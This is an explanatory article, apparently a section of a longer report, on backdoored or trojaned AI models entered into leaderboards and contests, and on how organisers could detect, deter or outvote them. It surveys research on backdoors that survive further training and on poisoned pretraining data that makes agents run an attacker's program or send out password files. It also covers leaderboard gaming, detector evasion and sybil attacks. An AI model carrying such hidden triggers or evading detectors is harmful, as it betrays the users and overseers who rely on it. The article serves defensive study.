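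Suri and colleagues achieved the four largest rises through a more ordinary kind of cheating, training the embedding and text models on the leaderboards' published test data. For the text models, this data was 198 science questions. The researchers compared each model with its starting point, not with a clean model trained on the same data, so these results don't show how much the hidden behaviour lowered a model's rank.

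The speech and image models are more informative because they had no test data to train on. The speech model lost five places. The image model gained two places on a measure of how well pictures match their prompts, but on picture quality it ranked eighth, while the clean original ranked second. Suri and colleagues call this a modest drop, which seems to understate a fall of six places in a field of 12. Adding a hidden behaviour can lower a model's rank, but a builder who starts from a leading model could probably still finish near the top.

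That may be enough to spread the model widely. In the month to May 2025, modified versions of existing models made up about 38% of text-generation downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

An outsider could not have used two of the routes in the table. OpenCompass doesn't accept outside models, and the researchers made their own image leaderboard because they knew of no public one based on a benchmark. Their survey lists 12 leaderboards that both accept outside models and make the test data public:

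| Kind of model | Scored on a benchmark | Ranked by votes |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | MTEB | MTEB Arena |
| Text generation | Open LLM, AlpacaEval, Open Multilingual, EQ-Bench, BFCL | Chatbot Arena |
| Text-to-image | none | Chatbot Arena (images) |
| Text-to-speech | TTSDS2 | TTS Arena |
| Speech-to-text | Open ASR | none |

The list describes the situation in mid-2025, and Arena has since restricted entries to first-party models. It is doubtful that TTSDS2 belongs on the list, because its reference recordings are secret, according to the same paper. For the voting arenas, "public" means that voters write the prompts or choose them from a known set.

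In voting arenas, the builder can also use a model's unusual behaviour to recognise it behind its anonymous label and vote for it. In local imitations of such arenas, Suri and colleagues could do this with error rates of 0.2% or less.

The main proposed defence is to divide the test data into three parts. Submitters could practise on a small part, the organiser would use a second to detect models that had trained on the practice questions, and a large secret part would decide the ranking. Other recommendations include verified accounts, frequent changes of voting prompts, automatic scans of model files and prominent warnings on models that users have reported. At present, a model's owner can close a report, and most users will then never see it.

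Secret test data would prevent the kind of cheating that produced the largest rises, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden behaviour. The speech model was scored on secret recordings and lost only five places. Scans can also fail. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a test in which a poisoned model file passed Hugging Face's scanners. The researchers removed the file immediately afterwards.

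### Hidden behaviour that survives further training

A buyer may not be able to remove a backdoor from a winning model by training it further. Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study found that models trained to write insecure code in response to a trigger kept doing so after safety training, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

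Zhan and colleagues tested whether ordinary training for coding work would be better at removing a trojan. They first trained three open models to send a file of passwords to an outsider whenever a certain comment appeared in the code, and all three did so in all 100 test cases. After training on examples of good work, the smallest model still sent the file in 8 cases, the middle one in 20 and the largest in 7. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then changed these figures by at most one case. When the researchers prepared the middle model to withstand such training, it still sent the file in 76 cases at the end.

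Their largest model also lost most of its coding ability. It solved 33.7% of a standard set of problems before the researchers modified it and 6.7% afterwards, which would ruin its chances in a competition. The training examples themselves may have caused the drop, rather than the hidden behaviour, because honest training on similar coding examples left the score at about 5%. The two smaller models, which had solved none of the problems, improved slightly.

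Entrants can also submit a trojaned model without knowing it, because language models learn from text that strangers post online. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and others, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers didn't test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns such a model into a usable assistant.

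Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a harmful behaviour planted in pretraining survives later training on clean data. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison in 0.1% of the text, and then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agents download and run an attacker's program when a folder name included a particular company's name. With 32 tries at each triggered prompt, the largest model did this at least once on 92.7% of prompts and the smallest on 13.1%.

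Ordinary tests did not reveal the hidden behaviour. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. This is better evidence than TrojanClimb's that a hidden behaviour need not lower a model's rank, because Hu and colleagues compared poisoned and clean models trained in the same way. But models this small would not win a serious general leaderboard today.

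The 250-document result doesn't necessarily extend to every kind of hidden behaviour. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents in their main experiments. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts. Training a model to output gibberish seems much easier than planting a specific action that has to survive further training. An owner who builds a trojaned entry on purpose can use as much poisoned data as they like, so these limits mainly protect honest entrants.

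Honest entrants may also pick up a trojan while trying to improve their scores. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built datasets that raise a model's benchmark score and plant a hidden behaviour. They tested 30 combinations of task, model and method. The score rose in every one, and the trigger worked in at least 82% of new cases. Between 2% and 10% of the examples were poisoned, so the rest could raise the score. In a contest, many entrants may use the same dataset, so an organiser who hopes to outvote a trojaned entry could find that several independent entries contain the same trojan.

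Even an organiser who does all the training can't be sure that a submitter's data is safe after testing it separately. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and each came with a prompt that mentioned the name Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, it answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

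Restricting a model to a fixed set of answers doesn't prevent trojans either. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports planting a hidden behaviour in a small model of this type by corrupting 5% of its training records.

### How many answers to check

Suppose that a fraction q of an entry's answers are false and the organiser checks n answers at random. The chance that every check misses is

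(1 − q)^n

With 0.1% of the answers false and 100 checks, this is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The organiser therefore has about a 9.5% chance of finding a false answer. To raise that chance to 95%, the organiser needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

which is about 3,000 checks.

| Share of answers that are false | Chance that 100 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
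| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

In a market with a million questions, 0.1% is 1,000 false answers, far more than an owner needs to favour one project.

The formula also holds only if one false answer is enough to prove cheating. This is reasonable when an agent tries to send out a password file, but honest models also make mistakes. If an honest entry gets 10% of its answers wrong, 100 checks will find about ten errors, give or take three, so one deliberate falsehood won't stand out. Even if the organiser knew the honest error rate exactly, it would need about 360,000 checks before a rise from 10% to 10.1% was twice the typical random variation.

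A submitted model is harder to check than a list of answers. If the trigger never occurs among the test items, checking more of them won't reveal the trojan. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents, for example, never ran the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks. *Distilled Human Judgment*, a post by an Ethereum Foundation employee, defines aligned AI as the AI that best conforms with human spot checks, a definition that a trojaned entry could meet.

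The organiser should at least choose the items to check after all entries are final, so that nobody can predict the sample.

### How large a stake has to be

As with copied entries, the stake has to grow as detection becomes less likely. If cheating would gain an owner G, and the organiser catches the cheat with probability d and cancels the gain, cheating loses money on average when the stake S satisfies

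S > G · (1 − d)/d

If the chance of being caught is 9.5%, the stake must be more than about 9.5 times the gain. An owner who could gain $20,000 would have to put up more than $190,000. With 3,000 checks, a stake of about $1,050 would be enough, but the checks would cost $30,000 at $10 each.

The calculation is simpler if every false answer is worth the same amount, g. With N answers and n checks, a stake of about g · N/n is enough however many answers the owner falsifies. If g is $1, N is a million and n is 100, the stake should be about $10,000. An owner who falsifies 1,000 answers gains more than one who falsifies ten, but is also more likely to be caught, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

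Some answers are worth far more than others, so the organiser should check the valuable ones more often. Otherwise, an owner will falsify only those. The organiser can keep the checks unpredictable by choosing answers at random, with each answer's chance of selection proportional to the money that depends on it.

Stakes are much less useful when the reward for cheating comes from outside the contest. The builder of a trojaned coding agent may want passwords from thousands of companies, and an organiser cannot estimate what those are worth or demand a stake to match. The harm may also appear long after the organiser has returned the stake. Holding stakes for longer would help, but at 5% interest, locking up $190,000 for a year costs an honest entrant $9,500.

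Owners who didn't know about the hidden behaviour could also lose their stake. Taking it anyway would encourage owners to examine their data and models carefully, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a careful owner could still adopt poisoned data. Small entrants may decide that the risk isn't worth taking.

### Letting anyone demand a check

Buterin has proposed letting anyone trigger a spot check, which a human jury would judge, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*. Random checks waste most of the jury's time on answers nobody doubts.

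Suppose a challenger pays a fee of F, loses it if the jury upholds the answer, and otherwise gets it back with a bounty of B. A challenge is worth making when the chance that the answer is false exceeds

F / (F + B)

With a fee of $50 and a bounty of $950, this is 5%. If each answer that challengers pick has a 5% chance of being false, 100 challenges will find at least one false answer about 99.4% of the time. If 0.1% of all answers are false, 100 random checks would find at least one only 9.5% of the time.

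Challengers need to see the entries, so the organiser should keep them sealed until the deadline, then publish them and allow time for challenges before paying anyone. In the earlier example of an owner who inflates their own project, other participants could easily notice an entry that gives one project 11% of the money. But the owner's $7,000 gain would cost the other 97 projects only about $72 each, so few of them would investigate without a bounty. The organiser can fund the bounty from the cheat's stake and should cap it at the size of the stake, as with bounties for confessions.

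Bounties can make it profitable to challenge sound answers when the jury is unreliable. Suppose a juror rejects a sound answer 40% of the time, about as often as Deep Funding's first jurors disagreed with one another. With one juror per challenge, challenging a sound answer would earn an average of $350. Even with a majority vote of nine independent jurors, it would earn more than $200. If eight of the nine had to reject the answer, the challenge would succeed only about 0.4% of the time and would lose money on average. The organiser would then catch only blatant falsehoods, but those best justify taking somebody's stake.

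Challenges are also unlikely to eliminate cheating, because people stop looking if they never find anything. If thoroughly examining an entry costs $50 and finding a false answer pays $1,000, looking is profitable only while more than 5% of entries contain one. Cheating could therefore settle around that level. The organiser could lower it by raising the bounty, or by planting its own false answers and paying whoever finds them.

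To challenge a submitted model, someone has to supply an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Finding an unknown trigger is a difficult technical problem, but users may come across it by accident, especially if it is an ordinary word or folder name. The organiser should therefore accept challenges, and hold at least part of the winner's stake, for some time after people start using the model.

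## Contests and studies on finding hidden triggers

An organiser who holds a submitted model can look for a trigger before a user stumbles on it, by running the model as often as it likes and reading its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the model does. The largest test of whether this access is enough was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 models that the testers trained for it, about half of them with a trojan.

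Each round of the programme covered one task. In the first rounds, the models recognised traffic signs. To plant a trojan, the testers added a coloured shape to some training pictures and changed their labels, so the model learned to misread a sign that carried the shape. They often added the shape to other kinds of sign but kept the correct labels, which taught the model to misread only the chosen kind. Later rounds covered object detection, text analysis, game-playing agents, malware detection and finally language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

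TrojAI was itself an open competition, in which teams submitted detectors. In most rounds the testers split the models into three sets. They published the first with the answers so that research teams could develop detectors. They kept the second secret and ran the detectors on it themselves, with no internet connection or human help. Teams could submit about every 12 hours and tune their detectors to the test scores, so the testers kept the third set as a secret holdout to measure how much this had helped.

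### Reading the weights

In weight analysis, the programme's faster approach, a team looks for traces of a trojan without running the model. The team computes statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight or the spread of the weights, and uses them to train a simple classifier on models known to be clean or trojaned.

One team used a simpler test for triggers that push every input into the same category. A network's last layer has a row of weights for each category, and such a trigger tends to leave unusually large positive weights in one row. The test adds up each row and calculates

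Q = (highest total − second highest) / (highest total − lowest)

For totals of 9.8, 10.1, 10.2, 10.4 and 14.0, Q is 3.6/4.2, or about 0.86. With five totals, Q would rarely exceed 0.71 by chance, so the last category is suspect.

Weight analysis takes little computing time. In six of seven rounds, one team's software checked all the models in less than an hour. But weight analysis usually needs labelled examples of similar models, and it worked less well on larger models because a trojan can be spread thinly over their many weights.

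How the builder trained the model also affects detection. Two networks trained from scratch can do the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so a detector learns little by comparing their weights position by position. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, a separate contest, supplied models trained from scratch for four image tasks. On one task, a TrojAI detector scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the team sorted each layer's weights by size before comparing them, the score rose to 0.87.

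Sorting made the same detector worse on models adapted from public ones, where the positions do carry information. For those models, a detector can subtract the public model's weights and examine only what the builder changed. Reese and colleagues say this makes detection significantly easier. Subtraction should help organisers, since many entrants start from a public model, but they have to know which one.

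### Reconstructing the trigger

The other main approach, trigger inversion, starts from the misbehaviour and searches for a trigger that would cause it. For a traffic-sign model, the detector takes clean pictures of stop signs and looks for a small patch that makes the model classify all of them as speed-limit signs. It repeats this for the other categories. Almost any model will misclassify a picture if the patch is large enough, so the detector looks for a category that needs an unusually small one. If most categories need a patch covering 15% of the picture and one needs only 2%, the detector has probably found a trigger or something close to it.

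Searching for a trigger takes much more computing than analysing weights, but it can produce the trigger itself, which an organiser could show to the owner or a jury. A suspicious pattern of weights only gives a probability that the model contains a trojan.

The main measure of accuracy was the chance that a detector finds a randomly chosen trojaned model more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. These are the best scores that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in a selection of rounds:

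| Task of the models under test | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising street signs (2022) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection (2022) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection (2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, random obstacles (2023) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection (2023) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic (2024) | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Neither approach did best on every task, and results on one task didn't carry over to the next. Both did poorly even on the models that checked network traffic, which were small by current standards, so size isn't the only difficulty. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, especially as models grew, but it assumes that the trigger is small and always the same.

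### Why language models are harder

Two teams using trigger inversion scored a perfect 1.00 in the first language-model round, in April 2024. Yet the report's summary calls large language models a security crisis and says new attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

The perfect scores came from only 12 test models. If six of those were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would still have about a 12% chance of clearing all six. The trojans were also crude. The testers had trained the models to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given the first word would readily supply the rest. In a later round, a triggered model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product, in wording that varied between answers.

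Searching for a text trigger is also harder in principle. With a picture, software can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the output, then adjust the pixels gradually until the label changes. Text doesn't allow such gradual changes, because a word is either there or not. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces has 125 trillion possible three-piece phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Better search methods can skip most of them, but the trigger may not be a phrase at all. Reese and colleagues describe work in which any text about a chosen subject, such as computer science, set off the hidden behaviour.

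Most contests on language models have tested only whether people can find a trigger they know exists. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants received a model with hundreds of planted trojans and had to find the triggers, according to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, an account by a team that won one of the tracks.

In a 2024 contest, the organisers gave entrants five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that had learned to refuse harmful requests. Each version had a secret ending that made it comply with any request it was added to. The organisers had corrupted a quarter of the training data, although about 4% would have been enough. They also supplied a clean model that scored how harmful an answer was, so entrants could measure whether their guesses were getting closer. The organiser of an ordinary competition has no such score, because it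 doesn't know what the hidden behaviour would be.

### Jane Street's dormant models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published a harder puzzle. It consisted of a small warm-up model and three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, each with a hidden trigger. Entrants could download the weights or use an online service to query the large models and inspect their internal activity. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an entrant's account, says the organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours planting the triggers.

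Very few entrants succeeded. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, summarises the results that Jane Street published afterwards:

| Model | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | the first 15 digits of pi | spells out the golden ratio | about 15 |
| Model 1 | a grid of dots and letter Os | treats the grid as a board in Conway's Game of Life and works out the next position | 3 |
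| Model 2 | undisclosed | undisclosed | none |
| Model 3 | undisclosed | undisclosed | none |

About 100 people entered, according to Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*.

The successes that entrants describe relied on comparing a model with its public original. One entrant explains the method in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*. For the warm-up model, the entrant exaggerated the builder's changes:

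new weights = original weights + α · (submitted weights − original weights)

With α at 1, this is the submitted model. At about 5, the model began reciting the golden ratio without any trigger, and at 10 it produced gibberish. The golden ratio suggested a mathematical trigger, and questions about pi soon set it off.

Running altered versions of the large models would have cost too much, so for model 1 the entrant looked for the main pattern in the changed weights and listed the words and symbols that matched it best. Dots and the letter O stood out in several early layers. The entrant gave the list to Google's Gemini, which soon produced the right hypothesis, and tests on grids confirmed it. The same method failed on models 2 and 3. The entrant had not solved any of the large models through weeks of prompting them and studying their activity.

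Kruger's experience shows how convincing a false solution can be. After six weeks and thousands of tests, he announced in March that he had solved all the models. He had found phrases that made each one stop refusing and write "I hate you" 100 times, and another participant congratulated him. When Jane Street released the answers in May, all of his solutions were wrong. The models had been following unusual instructions, as many models without hidden triggers do. Kruger had run much the same analysis of model 1's weights and seen the dots and Os, but had dismissed them as noise because "October" looked more meaningful.

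*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that telling model 1 the year was 2025 made it write less secure login code. The single word "Hello" had the same effect, which suggests that the model was just sensitive to the prompt's wording. A promising trigger for model 2 also worked on model 1. An organiser testing a suspicious entry should therefore run the same prompts on the public original and on other entries before accusing anyone.

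A smaller challenge in 2026 offered $51,200 for finding the one live trigger hidden among seven small models. The organisers say in *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* that every published scanner they could run on the model missed the trigger, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious. They had an interest in making their puzzle look hard, but they published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before launch, so they can't change it.

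### What an alarm is worth

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced a scanner in February 2026 for language models whose weights are public. A busy leaderboard needs a tool that can check large numbers of models, but the scanner's value depends heavily on how often it flags clean ones.

Take a competition with 1,000 entries, of which 1% are trojaned. A scanner detects 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

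| | Trojaned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 flagged entries, or about 15%, are trojaned. If half the entries were trojaned, as in TrojAI, about 95% of those flagged by the same scanner would be trojaned. For at least half of the flagged entries in the first competition to be trojaned, the scanner could flag no more than about 0.9% of clean models.

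These assumed error rates are better than many of TrojAI's results. If the suspicion scores of clean and trojaned models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that scores 0.92 on TrojAI's measure and flags 5% of clean models would catch only about 63% of trojaned ones. Catching 90% would require a score of about 0.98.

A second scanner with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first's. About 77% of the entries that both scanners flagged would then be trojaned. But the same feature of a model that nobody tampered with may mislead both scanners. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" trojans on their own by learning a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. They also report that false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, often because a detector mistook ordinary errors for a trojan.

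An alarm should therefore lead to further investigation, because an organiser who confiscates an owner's stake based on an alarm alone would mostly punish honest people. The investigation could include the training data. In one blind audit, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded. That model had a hidden objective rather than a trigger, but an owner who planted a trigger through training data would have to remove the evidence from the data or forge a replacement.

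The contests also provide little evidence about an opponent who responds to the detector. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues consider the research on poisoned data poorly matched to the threats that matter. TrojAI's testers made later rounds harder after seeing what the detectors could do, but nobody retrained the test models to evade a detector once a team had submitted it.

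While preparing the Android malware round, the testers tried an existing detector that scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger. A builder in a real competition who knew this would use that method. If the scanner is public, the builder can also train several trojaned models and submit one that passes. If the scanner misses 10% of trojaned models and the misses are independent, ten attempts would give the builder about a 65% chance of success. Keeping some of the scanning methods secret would make this harder, but owners would then struggle to contest a false alarm.

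### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't solve the problem in every case. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in 2022 that a builder can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal, provided that certain problems are as hard as cryptographers and statisticians believe. An efficient test is one whose running time doesn't explode as the model grows. The three constructions cover different models and give the tester different access:

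| Models covered | What the tester can use | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | the answers to any inputs the tester chooses | forging a digital signature |
| Classifiers trained with random Fourier features, a method that picks most of the model at random and trains only the last step | the complete model and its training data | a problem related to lattice cryptography |
| Simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights | the complete model and its training data | finding a faint pattern in high-dimensional data |

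The first construction uses a digital signature, a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. The backdoored classifier treats the finest details of its input, such as the last digits of each pixel's brightness, as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer its builder wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the two classifiers differ, so more spot checks won't help.

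This result matters most to an organiser who can only query a model on its owner's servers. An organiser who holds the model may be able to see the part that checks signatures. Requiring a standard architecture would make that part harder to hide, since the builder couldn't simply attach a separate checking program.

In the other two constructions, even full access isn't enough. The builder secretly chooses the "random" part of the model so that it contains a pattern only the builder can exploit, and the result looks like an honest random choice. But these models are far simpler than today's language models, which the proofs don't cover. The theorems therefore rule out a scanner that works on every possible model, but one might still work on the models people actually enter.

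### Removing a trojan without finding it

An organiser may not need to know whether a model is trojaned if it can make any trojan harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is sometimes possible even when detection isn't. The method requires only query access to the model, but the correct answers must follow a suitable mathematical pattern.

The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input and the numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. For any number r,

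f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To get an answer for an input x that may contain a trigger, the organiser picks r at random, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question looks random on its own, so the builder can't arrange for the trigger to appear in it. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time for any x. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common answer reduces the error further. The 2024 paper proves results of this kind for correct answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and gives a method that needs more computation for another class of functions.

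Most questions to a language model have no such pattern. An organiser can't recover a good summary of one document from the summaries of two random ones, for example. Deep Funding's comparisons come closer, because if a model rates project A at twice project C, and C at three times project B, its ratings imply that A deserves six times as much as B. The organiser could compare A and B through a randomly chosen third project, which would avoid a trigger that requires both names together, but not one that requires only A's name.

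For models without this structure, TrojAI's teams tried practical repairs, such as adjusting the weights or correcting the model's internal activity while it ran. The testers scored each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in the trigger's success rate / original success rate) × (ability after repair / ability before)

A repair that cuts the trigger's success from 90% to 9% and lowers the model's test score from 60 to 54 has a fidelity of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. In the image round, the method that corrected internal activity reached at least 0.94. In the language-model round, the best fidelity that Reese and colleagues show was 0.52, about what a repair would score if it halved the trigger's success without lowering the test score. They conclude that complete removal is still unsolved.

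Repairs also tend to make clean models somewhat worse. An organiser who repaired only flagged entries would mostly handicap honest owners, because so many alarms are false. It would be fairer to apply the same repair to every entry before scoring and release only the repaired versions. The ranking would then apply to the models people download, and an owner would gain nothing from a trojan that the repair removed.

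## Tests of whether entries are independent

An organiser may not need to find or repair a trojaned entry if enough honest entries can outvote it. Suppose eight honest models estimate that a project deserves 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3% of a grant, and an attacker enters 11% under one or more names.

| False entries | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 1.0% |
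| 7 | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| 9 | 6.3% | 11% |

One false entry doubles the average but doesn't change the median, the middle answer. Seven can push the median only to the edge of the honest range, but nine let the attacker set it and win a majority vote. Entering nine copies of one model costs almost nothing where identities are free, and Douceur's theorem means that the organiser can't distinguish such identities from separate entrants unless an authority vouches for them. Combining entries is therefore a good defence only if most of them have different, honest owners.

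### Averaging with dishonest contributors

Most of the evidence comes from federated learning, in which several parties, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their data. In each round, every party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a server, which combines them. The server's operator, like a contest organiser, can't see how a party produced its changes.

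The simplest way to combine contributions is to average them. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no averaging rule tolerates even one dishonest contributor, who can always cancel out the rest. For example, if nine honest contributions add up to 9, an attacker can bring the average of all ten to −5 by sending −59.

A rule called Krum keeps the contribution that has the closest neighbours. With n contributors, at most f of them dishonest, Krum adds up the squared distances from each contribution to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the one with the lowest total. It requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so 20 contributors can include at most eight dishonest ones. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant that tolerates any number of dishonest contributors below half.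 According to *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025), the problem is provably intractable once half the contributors are dishonest, so no rule can do better without outside help.

An honest majority isn't always enough. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) tested the median, Krum and two similar rules against several attacks, and each rule worked in some cases and failed in others.

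An organiser can also lose its honest majority by sampling entries. Suppose an attacker owns 30 of 100 entries, and the organiser saves money by putting each question to ten entries drawn at random. The attacker would hold a majority of at least six on about 3.9% of questions. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) describes the same failure in federated learning, where attackers who are a minority overall can be the majority in a particular round.

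### Contributors that look too alike

If sybils all push a model in the same direction, their contributions should resemble one another. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) used this idea in a defence called FoolsGold. The paper first showed that an attack can succeed with only a few sybils. Ten honest contributors, each with examples of only one digit, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Two sybils joined with pictures of 1s labelled as 7s, and the finished model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s. The sybils were only a sixth of the contributors, but they outnumbered the one honest contributor who had any 1s. In an AI competition, an attacker might likewise need to outnumber only the entries that have relevant information about an obscure question.

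FoolsGold adds up everything that each contributor has sent so far and compares the totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two totals point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A contributor's basic weight is

1 − (its similarity to the contributor it most resembles)

Two sybils with a similarity of 0.95 would each get a weight of 0.05, while an honest contributor whose closest match has a similarity of 0.2 would get 0.8. FoolsGold then pushes high weights towards 1 and low ones towards 0, so that an attacker can't make up for tiny weights by adding many more sybils. It also reduces the penalty for honest contributors who resemble a sybil.

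FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 sybils against ten honest contributors. It did worst against a single attacker, because that attacker had no partner to resemble. Fung and colleagues also combined it with a version of Krum set to expect one attacker, and the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five sybils at the same time.

*ProDiGy* (2025) points out that robust averaging treats similarity between contributions as a sign of honesty, while sybil defences treat it as a sign of collusion. An attacker can exploit either assumption by choosing how much its contributions vary.

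Fung and colleagues tried to evade their own defence, FoolsGold. Two sybils added opposite random noise to their contributions, so the contributions looked different but the noise cancelled out in the sum. This worked when FoolsGold compared every number in the model, but not when it compared only the most important tenth. A more patient attacker could send harmful contributions only when its sybils looked sufficiently different. This could still succeed, but at a strict setting the attacker needed at least ten sybils for every honest contributor who opposed them.

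*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) compared these defences on a harder task. Ten simulated hospitals trained a model on real patient records to predict deaths in hospital. The score is the chance that the model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. Without an attack, the defences scored roughly 0.87 to 0.9. The table gives the scores when ten sybils joined the ten hospitals.

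| Defence | Identical sybils | Sybils that add different noise | Sybils trained on reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Krum | below 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | failed (0.46 with only five sybils) | 0.89 |
| Identity check | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

With only five sybils, the median and Krum withstood all three attacks. FoolsGold failed against five noisy sybils because the noise made them look less alike than the hospitals, which were learning similar medical patterns. It reduced the hospitals' weight until the sybils had all of it. With less noise, FoolsGold withstood the attack but the median failed. An attacker who knows which defence the server uses can therefore choose the amount of noise accordingly.

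The identity check accepted contributions only from hospitals with a credential from a trusted authority. No sybil had a credential, so the check necessarily stopped them all, but it couldn't stop a genuine hospital from cheating. When the two largest hospitals reversed their labels and the server averaged the contributions, the model scored 0.81, 0.22 and 0.20 in three runs. When the server used the median instead, the model scored 0.89. The combination works because the check keeps sybils from becoming a majority and the median limits the effect of a dishonest minority. Hospitals already have licences that an authority can verify, but most entrants to an AI contest have nothing similar.

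Tertulino and colleagues also mention a system that tolerates a dishonest majority by scoring each contribution against a small set of data that the server trusts. The jury in Buterin's market has much the same role. Its answers set the weights, so nine copies of a bad entry can't simply outvote eight good ones. But this protects only against mistakes that the jury's spot check reveals.

### Honest entries that fail together

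Even without an attacker, a vote can fail because honest models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
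| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Other things being equal, sharing a developer raised models' agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points on HELM. Sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only one of the two leaderboards with consistent architecture data. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Competitions that select the most accurate models therefore tend to select models that make similar mistakes.

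Models may agree on wrong answers partly because one wrong option is more plausible than the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

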